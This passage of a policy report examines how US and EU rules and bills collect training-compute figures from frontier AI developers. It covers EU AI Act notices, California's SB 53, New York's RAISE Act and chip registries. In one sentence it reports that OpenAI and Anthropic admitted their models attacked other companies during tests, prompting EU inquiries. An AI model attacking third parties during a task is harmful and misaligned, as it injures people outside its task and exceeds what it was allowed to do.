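Two organisations that favoured reporting told the bureau that the proposal would require too little disclosure. Chaudhry called it a promising first step. He wanted companies to disclose unexpected dangerous capabilities within a week of discovering them, because important developments could occur between quarterly reports. He also asked for the raw data from red-team tests, including unusual results that companies might discard. An average could hide a single test in which a model gave dangerous help. He requested anonymised details of the testers' expertise and conflicts of interest as well.

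These additions would have made the reports more informative but also more work to prepare. The bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours did not include that work. Raw results from tests related to biological weapons would also do more harm than a summary if they leaked.

Chaudhry's proposals on hardware would have filled the gaps in the rule's list of topics. Developers would report which hardware they had used for each reportable run, and data centres would report the type and number of their chips as part of a national chip registry. Chip makers would report large sales. The bureau could then compare reports from companies with different interests. If a developer reported no large runs but its cloud provider reported renting it 100,000 chips for three months, the bureau would know to ask more questions. Under the rule as proposed, the bureau would have relied mostly on what each company said about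 itself. The Act would have allowed inspections, but the rule contained no procedure for them.

Employees could provide another check. Chaudhry recommended a confidential channel for them to contact the bureau directly. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also recommends a voluntary channel for individual staff and third parties. Such channels would help most with omissions that many employees know about, such as an unreported training run, and less with an error in a FLOP calculation that only a few engineers had seen.

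### After the order was revoked

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the reports but left the Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation in place. The proposed rule cited both the Act and the revoked order as its authority, so the department would have had to revise it before issuing a final version.

The department appears to have neither completed the rule nor formally withdrawn it. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, an unofficial index of federal notices, lists the September 2024 proposal as the only document in its docket. The federal government's *Regulatory Reform Report*, which lists regulatory and deregulatory actions completed in fiscal year 2025, has no entry for it under the Commerce Department. This evidence is not conclusive, because an agency can abandon a proposal without announcing it. Either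 way, a proposed rule creates no duties for companies until an agency makes it final.

The Commerce Department's power to demand these reports comes from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which expires unless Congress renews it. Most of the Act's powers lapsed on 30 September 2025, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, an alert from the law firm Haynes Boone. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few permanent sections, and section 705 is not among them, so the power to demand reports lapsed too.

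Congress revived the Act that November, at first until 30 January 2026. In December it extended the Act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). President Trump signed another short extension in early September 2026, as part of a temporary funding law. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) confirms that the law covers defence production, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) gives the new expiry date as 11 December 2026. Section 705 is therefore in force, but it will expire on that date unless Congress extends it again.

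A House bill would extend the Act to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill. The House bill would let the president prioritize government orders only in declared emergencies, but that restriction applies to a different part of the Act from section 705.

The bureau still surveys other industries. In November 2026 the US government announced that the bureau and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for defence, according to Newsroom America. While section 705 remains in force, the administration could send AI developers another compulsory survey without a new law. The administration could ask directly for chip counts and training compute, and the answers would again be confidential.

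## Notification and documentation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, unlike the American proposal, is in force. Since 2 August 2025 developers of the largest models have had to give the European Commission an estimate of their training compute, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't. The estimates are confidential, and the public has a right only to a list of these models.

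### Who has to report, and to whom

The duty to notify applies to a legal category called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, places a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can't test for these before training, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider can show otherwise. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American order.

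The provider is the company that places the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Selling access online counts as placing it on the market, and so does using the model internally for work essential to a service for others. A model used only for research before any release falls outside the definition, so the Commission may never learn of a large training run that leads to no product.

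Article 52 of the Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting when the model passes the compute threshold or when the provider knows that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how this should work. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider has to reserve its chips well ahead, so it should estimate the total training compute before the main pretraining run begins. The notice must give this estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider arrived at it. The American proposal did not require a number. However, an early notice gives only a forecast, and Article 52 doesn't require a second notice if the final total is different.

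A provider may argue, along with its notice, that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission then considers actual or predicted test results and how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also add a model to the category when the model's compute is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

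If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and impose a fine, but only once it finds out about the model. Article 52 puts no duty on the cloud companies that host training runs, so the Commission has no second set of reports to compare with the developer's. Whistleblowers and others can, however, contact the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, through tools that Mätzler mentions in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Published estimates could also alert officials to a missing notice.

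The second duty is to keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI of the Act includes training compute, training time and energy consumption. This duty covers far more models. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The provider hands over the documentation only when the AI Office asks for it, and national authorities must request it through the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those with systemic risk. For a model below 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office may therefore have no compute figure unless it has asked for one.

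Companies that build products on a model receive a separate set of documents. The Commission's description of these includes the model's architecture and parameters but not its compute. A company that knew a dense model's parameter count would need only the number of training tokens to estimate the compute by the model method.

| Duty | Information on compute | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice under Article 52(1) | Total FLOP to two significant figures, and the method | The Commission |
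| Technical documentation under Annex XI | Compute, training time and energy | The AI Office on request, and national authorities through it |
| Documents for companies that build on the model | Parameters, but no compute figure | Those companies |
| List under Article 52(6) | None required, only which models have systemic risk | The public |

Article 78 requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets. Article 55(3), as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, applies this requirement to anything the authorities obtain under the risk duties for the largest models. The notices and technical documentation are therefore confidential, while the published list names the models but gives no figures.

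Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. If it was available in the EU from the start, the Commission may have no notified figure for it until two years after its release.

### When later training counts

The Commission counts cumulative training compute toward the 10^25 threshold, including fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. For the lower 10^23 threshold, it counts only the compute that directly changes the model's parameters. A model can therefore have two correct totals, and its documentation needs to specify which one it gives.

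The annex on counting does not mention reinforcement learning by name. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer's software adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The compute for these adjustments counts because they change parameters. The compute for the attempts should count too, under the Commission's general rule that providers include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Developers often train a second model to score the attempts, and they may leave out the compute for training it. The annex does not specify whether the compute for running that model counts, though the general rule suggests that it does.

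Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and generating text takes about two.

| Stage | Calculation | Compute (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 14 × 10^12 | 8.4 |
| Generating 2 trillion tokens of private training text | 2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the best 0.5 trillion of those tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 0.5 × 10^12 | 0.3 |
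| Reinforcement learning: generating 2 trillion tokens of attempts | 2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 | 0.4 |
| Reinforcement learning: training on those attempts | 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 | 1.2 |
| Total | | 10.7 |

The base model is at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold of 10^25. The total crosses the threshold a little over halfway through reinforcement learning and reaches 1.1 × 10^25 for the finished model, which is the figure the notice would give. If the developer planned every stage from the start, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of estimating the total, possibly before pretraining. If it decided on the last stage only later, the two weeks would run from when it knew that the total would pass the threshold. The guidelines treat everything a provider does after the start of the main pretraining run as work on the same model, so the later stages do not create a new one.

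The permitted 30% margin of error matters for a model near the threshold. Providers may choose their own estimation method, and an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is within the margin even if the true total is 1.04 × 10^25, so a provider could reasonably conclude that it need not notify. The Commission also learns little from the second significant figure in a notice, because the true total behind a reported 2.3 × 10^25 could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25.

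The hardware method can also overstate the total. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed. Providers may leave this repeated work out of the total, but a measurement of how busy the chips were includes it. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations to the usual six, so a total from chip records could be a third too high unless the provider corrects it.

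### When another company does the later training

The Commission generally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. It reasons that a change of that size is likely to alter the model's capabilities or risks significantly.

In the example, the stages after pretraining add up to 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 27% of the original compute. If a second, independent company carried them out, it would not become a provider, because it would have used less than a third of the original compute. The first company's model would be below 10^25 FLOP, so neither company would have to notify the Commission, even though the finished model and its total compute would be the same. If the second company had used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have become a provider. It would probably have had to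 notify the Commission, because the guidelines say that the total should include the compute behind any existing parameters that a developer builds on.

A third of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so another company could use almost 17 times the systemic-risk threshold to modify the model without becoming a provider. But if the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies instead. For a systemic-risk model this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 50 times lower. If a developer keeps its compute secret, the companies that modify its models can therefore face a stricter limit.

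The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use more than a third of the original model's training compute, and says that this threshold is mainly meant for the future. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model and exceeds the threshold must itself notify the Commission.

### The documentation form

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides a standard form for the technical documentation. Independent experts drafted the code, and signing it is voluntary. The Commission and the member states accept it as a way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

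The form is more specific than the Act about how precisely to report training compute. The AI Office receives the figure to two significant figures, while national authorities receive only the order of magnitude, so they would see a run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP as 10^26. The form also covers training time, in both calendar days and chip-days, and energy in megawatt-hours.

The AI Office can roughly check these entries against each other. Chip-days multiplied by a chip's peak speed and a plausible utilisation should give about the compute the provider stated, and energy divided by chip-days should be consistent with the chips' power rating. If the office found a large discrepancy, it could ask the provider about it. Outside researchers can't run these checks because signing the code does not oblige a company to publish the completed form.

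### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month of receiving them. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Both describe questions about providers' general duties and further questions about systemic risk.

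According to Mondaq, one group of requests covered security, independent testing and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Those companies had to supply summaries and explain how they complied with copyright law. Neither account mentions a request for training compute. The Commission could have asked for it, since its powers cover all the technical documentation, and providers may have supplied it anyway.

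The Commission did not name the companies at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later reported that the Commission was seeking information from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reports that the Commission questioned the two companies about safety incidents. A company with inadequate safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

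The choice of subjects suggests that the AI Office prioritised security and copyright. This may matter little for a model with systemic risk, because the provider should already have sent a compute figure with its notice. For smaller models, the AI Office learns how much compute was used only if it asks.

### Does training compute still identify the leading models?

Critics say the threshold now covers too many models. In 2025 the European Commission wrote that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk and that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros. Much larger runs have since become possible. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days, and Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 50 times that much compute. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected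 tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The category was meant for the most advanced models but could soon include many that are well behind them.

France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. He added that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the classification.

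Raising the threshold would not help with capable models that take little compute to train, whether they owe their ability to better algorithms or to more computation on each answer. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one. For example, the trillion-parameter model from the first section, trained with 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, would use 2 × 10^24 FLOP to write one trillion tokens of training text. Training a 50-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including that text, would take another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model's official total would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, because the larger model's training doesn't count. Yet some of its ability would come from a model that took about 60 times as much compute to train.

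The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It uses compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. The number is also available before training, an advantage that is harder to get from other measures. A benchmark requires a trained model, or at least a forecast of its score, and a count of users requires a released model. If the Commission relied on either alone, it would usually learn about a model later.

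The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, looked at possible additions. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists the subjects of the centre's six reports, which include safety benchmarks, a model's reach, and the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues, who wrote the threshold report, recommend selecting only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. To keep doing so, the threshold would have to rise as the leading models use more compute. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, a fixed threshold would be out of date within a year or two.

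Other provisions of the Act address part of the criticism. A provider can contest the classification of a model that passes the threshold but lags in capability, and the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. Both processes take time and expert work, so they suit a few unusual cases better than dozens of models a year.

The criticism matters less for reporting than for regulating risk, because compute figures would still be useful if their link with capability weakened. Researchers would need them to measure how much it had weakened, and forecasters would use them to follow the industry's growth. But the same threshold triggers both the notice and the costly duties to test models and reduce risks. If the EU raised it to 10^26 FLOP to spare smaller companies those duties, it would also lose the notices for new models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a range that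 includes Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25). A separate, lower threshold for the notice would avoid this. It would add little work, because a provider already has to estimate its compute to know whether it has crossed the threshold.

The threshold is still 10^25 in the Commission's text of Article 51, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026. The article requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do by delegated act, without a new law. In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief the member states that September. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to energy reporting and to the criteria for systemic risk, which could supplement compute.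 In April Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission's overview of providers' duties describes the threshold as "currently under review".

### The public list and a fuller registry

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but sets no deadline. In late 2026 it was unclear whether the Commission had published the list. The Commission's web page for Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list of models, and its overview of providers' duties gives an email address for notifications but not the number received. There is no reliable public count of notifications, so outsiders can't compare it with the number of models they believe to be above 10^25 FLOP.

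Readers could learn little about compute even from a complete list. The Act doesn't require the list to include any figures, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. A model's absence would be just as hard to interpret. Its training compute might be under 10^25 FLOP, its provider might have persuaded the Commission that the model wasn't among the most advanced, or the provider might not have notified the Commission. The Commission must also protect trade secrets when it publishes the list, which could justify leaving out a model still in training.

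Some proposals go further. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, called for a national registry of large AI models in the United States. A registry can be confidential and serve only the government. A public one would be a fuller version of the EU's list, and each model's entry might give the provider, release date, training compute, estimation method and date of the latest correction.

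The EU would need to collect little new information. The notice already contains the compute estimate and the method, and the technical documentation contains the training time and energy use. The Act also already provides for registering high-risk AI systems in an EU database. The main additions would be a duty to replace the forecast with a final figure after training and a legal basis for publishing it despite the confidentiality rules.

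Companies would object that the figures reveal trade secrets, as Google did when it declined to disclose its training compute. Rounding would address much of this objection, but coarse rounding would hide the trend. If entries gave only the order of magnitude and leading runs kept growing fivefold a year, the published figure would change about once every 17 months. Rounding to one significant figure would be far more informative and would still not show competitors how a developer had divided its compute between model size and training data.

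## US state laws and bills in Congress that use compute thresholds

California and New York have passed AI safety laws that apply to developers of models above 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The laws use compute only to determine who must comply, and neither requires a developer to publish its training compute or report it to the state. One bill in Congress would include compute in a required disclosure, but a federal agency would decide what the public sees.

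### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts compute from the original training run together with compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal left unclear whether to add such stages together. The European Commission's guidelines settle whether compute for generating training data or for failed runs counts, but SB 53 does not, so a developer could be above 10^26 by one method and below it by the other.

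A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training such a model and intends to use that much compute. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Google DeepMind, for example, would count its parent company's revenue.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report has to include:

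- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on them

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Neither list covers compute, chips or training time. The law encourages developers to disclose more but doesn't require it.

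The report doesn't have to state that the model exceeds 10^26 operations. The publication of a report is only weak evidence that it does, because developers often publish similar documents for smaller models, and SB 53 accepts a system card, which many developers already issue with a release, if it contains the required information.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. The EU's approach produces more information about compute, because the Commission receives an actual figure and California's public documents don't include one.

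Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. These incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law, cover events such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, not inputs such as compute. From 2027 the office will send the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymised totals.

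The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish the basic transparency report but faces no penalty under this provision if it doesn't.

The lack of a compute figure also makes it harder to check who must comply. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that wrongly puts its run at 0.9 × 10^26 operations never has to state that number to anyone. The state would need to investigate or rely on outside estimates, which are scarce for recent closed models. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. Requiring developers to publish a rounded FLOP figure would help outsiders do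 so.

SB 53 provides for one study of computing capacity. A consortium would plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and the plan must include an analysis of California's public, private and non-profit cloud infrastructure. This part takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and it doesn't require companies to supply any data.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original version used a different test, covering models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and in March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced much of the text with California's. The act takes effect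 on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold as California and the same $500 million revenue test for large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the revenue test replaced one based on compute. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

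The list of items for the transparency report, in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), matches California's and likewise omits compute. The main differences are in what developers file with the state:

- They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.
- Large developers send quarterly risk summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has to agree to any other schedule.
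- Large developers also file a disclosure statement with their business names, addresses and, if privately held, major owners. They renew it every two years or when ownership changes.

The Act, as quoted in the Wiley alert, also lets the office adopt rules with "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency". New York could therefore require developers to report training compute without passing another law. The office would have to explain how the figure helps with safety, but that shouldn't be difficult because the law already uses compute to identify potentially dangerous models. The office could then include industry totals in the annual report it must send to the governor and legislature starting in 2028, as long as the totals revealed no trade secrets.

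### A bill that would require compute disclosure

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), introduced in March 2026 by Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs, would require developers to disclose how they train and evaluate large models. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a year to write the rules, which would apply 90 days after the FTC issued them. If the FTC took the full year, developers' first duties would begin about 15 months after enactment.

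The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) lists the subjects that the FTC's rules must cover. The eighth is:

> "Information on the computational power used to train and operate a foundation model."

This clause goes further than the state laws but does not guarantee a public FLOP figure. The FTC would decide which information developers publish and which they submit only to the agency. It would also have to choose the unit, the precision and the method of counting. "Information on" compute could mean a number to two significant figures or a statement that the model exceeded 10^26 operations.

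The word "operate" would also cover the compute used to answer users. If the FTC asked for monthly totals, the public would get some idea of deployment volume. If it asked for compute per token, the answer could reveal the model's size. Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token for a dense model and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for training. Dividing the first figure by two gives 400 billion parameters, and the model method then gives about 50 trillion training tokens. Google has objected to publishing its compute on similar grounds. Suitably rounded monthly totals would largely avoid the problem.

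The bill would let developers redact information to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. Unlike both state laws, it does not list trade secrets as a reason for redaction. As written, it would therefore make it harder for a company to withhold its compute figure for purely commercial reasons once the FTC had decided to make it public.

The bill would also cover companies that never train a model above 10^26 operations. A company qualifies if it offers a foundation model with any one of these features:

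- more than 10 million monthly users, including those who reach it through other companies' products
- more than 10 million monthly downloads
- more than 10^26 operations of training compute
- high performance at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, public health, civil rights or certain other interests

Once one model qualifies, the company would have to provide information about every foundation model it offers. Fully open-source models are exempt, but the bill doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether a model with public parameters but private training data would be exempt.

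The FTC would enforce H.R. 8094 under its existing powers against unfair or deceptive practices. The bill has no clause overriding state law, so developers would have to follow it alongside the California and New York laws. The law firm Alston & Bird considers the bill unlikely to pass unchanged.

### The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), put forward in July, is much closer to the state laws. The text of 22 July had no bill number or committee. The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds two tiers based on revenue and AI spending. A large frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large one, the amounts are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

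Developers would publish transparency reports with nearly the same contents as California's, which also omit compute. Large developers would send the Commerce Department quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. They would also register every year, giving their addresses, contacts and major owners, but not their compute or spending. The department would publish a list of registered companies. Readers could infer that each listed company had passed the compute threshold and both financial thresholds, but not by how much.

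Compute figures could reach the government through audits. Each very large developer would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on how well the developer managed catastrophic risk. The organisation could examine any records it reasonably needed, presumably including compute logs. The Commerce Department could request the full reports and supporting material. The developer could remove trade secrets from the version released to the public.

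The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The department would review the threshold at least every two years. If the compute used in leading training runs kept growing at the rate Epoch AI estimates for past years, it would increase about 25-fold in two years.

The FRONTIER Act is the main threat to state rules on compute disclosure. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits or incident reporting. Transparency here includes disclosures about a model's training when they relate to catastrophic risk, so a New York rule that required compute figures for safety reasons would probably be invalid. The effect on existing California and New York laws is less certain because of the word "new". States could still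 apply general laws that don't target AI developers, which might allow a survey of data centres' electricity use.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and to give the department information about the models on request. The department could ask for compute figures, but developers would report them to the government, not to the public.

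| Law or bill | Who has the fullest duties | Compute in the required disclosures | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Above 10^26 and $500 million in annual revenue | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Above 10^26 and $500 million in annual revenue | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| H.R. 8094 | Any one of the four features listed above | Yes, but the FTC decides what is public | As under existing FTC law |
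| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26, $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | No | $1 million per violation for each day, or $10 million for breaching an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model |

### Covering models or companies

Coverage under all these laws and bills depends at least partly on a property of a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for basing coverage on the company instead. Its sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The amount is illustrative, and Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could instead count only spending on compute.

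Their main example is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It did better than many larger models at coding and mathematics, partly because it used more computation on each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations. They cite research from Microsoft that suggests a size of 100 billion parameters, while warning that the figure may be wrong. If it is right and the model is dense, the number of training tokens needed to reach the threshold would be:

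10^26 ÷ (6 × 100 × 10^9) ≈ 167 trillion tokens

That is more than ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so o1-mini was probably well below the threshold. If OpenAI released a similar model today, SB 53 would not require a transparency report for it, even though OpenAI is large and has other models that may be above the threshold. A spending test would cover OpenAI as a company, and the law could then require information about all its models. H.R. 8094 would have much the same effect, because OpenAI would qualify through its more popular models.

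The tests differ most for companies outside the top few. The table below applies them to four hypothetical developers but leaves out H.R. 8094's test for risky capabilities.

| | Market leader | Well-funded start-up | Popular low-cost developer | Research-heavy company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, FLOP | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Revenue, last year | $10 billion | $40 million | $800 million | $100 million |
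| Revenue, three years | $18 billion | $60 million | $1.5 billion | $200 million |
| AI spending, last year | $8 billion | $1.5 billion | $300 million | $2 billion |
| AI spending, three years | $15 billion | $2 billion | $700 million | $4 billion |
| Monthly users | 300 million | 2 million | 30 million | 1 million |
| **SB 53 and RAISE Act** | Full duties | Basic duties | Not covered | Not covered |
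| **FRONTIER Act** | Very large | Large | Not covered | Not covered |
| **H.R. 8094** | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| **Carnegie test** | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

The start-up shows the weakness of a revenue test. It has trained a model with twice the threshold compute, but because it has few customers and little revenue, neither state would require it to publish its risk assessments. Only the Carnegie test covers the research-heavy company, which spends $2 billion a year on experiments and smaller models. However, that test does not cover the low-cost developer, whose model has 30 million users.

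Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that compute thresholds will become harder to apply. If a deployed model keeps learning, for example, lawmakers would have to decide whether all the compute used to run it counts as training. States could decide this differently, and developers might adjust their accounting to stay below a threshold. A spending test is also hard to define, since a company can divide its costs among subsidiaries or classify AI research as something else. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already deal with this kind of evasion in banking and bankruptcy law, and that it would be easy to spot among so few companies.

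They take more seriously the objection that, as better methods make training cheaper, dangerous capabilities could spread to developers that spend far less than the leaders, and a spending test would miss them. A compute threshold would miss many of them too, for the same reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such developers would need other rules and suggest a hybrid as a possible intermediate step, in which one model above 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under the law.

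Whether a compute reporting law should cover models or companies depends mostly on the quantity reported. A model threshold suits a report on a single training run. Research compute and deployment volume are continuous, so a law that covers companies and requires regular reports would suit them better. Such a law would also avoid disputes over whether a modified model counts as a new one.

Neither kind of test works well for chip stocks. Oracle and CoreWeave own many of the chips that frontier developers use, but renting out chips doesn't make a company a frontier developer. The Carnegie test counts spending on developing models, not on building data centres for customers. H.R. 8094 might cover a cloud company that offers access to another developer's popular model, but only for information about that model. A law on chip stocks would need its own threshold, based on how many chips a company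 owns or controls.

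## Counting AI chips through export rules and registries

A law on chip stocks must specify who counts the chips and how many a company must own before it has to report. Export controls already require some companies to count chips. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires monthly reports on certain shipments of AI chips abroad, but the reports are confidential and don't cover chips that stay in the United States. A register of chips inside the country has only been proposed.

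### Where chips can be counted

A chip passes through several companies before it is used. A designer such as Nvidia orders it from a factory, another firm packages and tests it, and a server maker builds it into a machine. The owner then installs the machine in its own data centre or in someone else's. These companies could reach different totals even if they all counted honestly.

| Who counts | What the count covers | Why it differs from the number of chips in use |
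|---|---|---|
| Factory or packaging firm | Chips made for each designer | Some are faulty or never sold |
| Designer | Chips sold in a period | Some are still in warehouses, and chips a designer keeps for itself involve no sale |
| Server maker | Chips delivered inside machines | The buyer may be a reseller or may ship the machines elsewhere |
| Data-centre operator | Chips on its premises | Some may be in storage, and its own chips in other companies' buildings are missing |
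| Owner | Chips it owns on a given date | Some may be in storage or awaiting installation |

Factories and designers count the chips they make or sell over a period, so adding up their figures gives the total ever made or sold, including chips that owners have since scrapped. If a designer sells a million chips a year for four years, and owners have scrapped all the chips from the first year and 200,000 from the second, total sales are 4 million but the stock is 2.8 million.

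Few companies can make advanced chips, so counting chips at the factory would require the fewest reports. Manufacturers know which designer ordered a chip but usually not who will own it. They already have to report transactions with newer customers to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under its rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule is meant to keep restricted companies from obtaining chips and doesn't measure total output.

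### What the November 2026 rule requires

US export rules barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but they could apparently still rent them in other countries. A 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China without explicitly mentioning rentals, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet the demand. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule covered some rentals all along. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, under this reading, the rule applies where a restricted company is the buyer or uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity.

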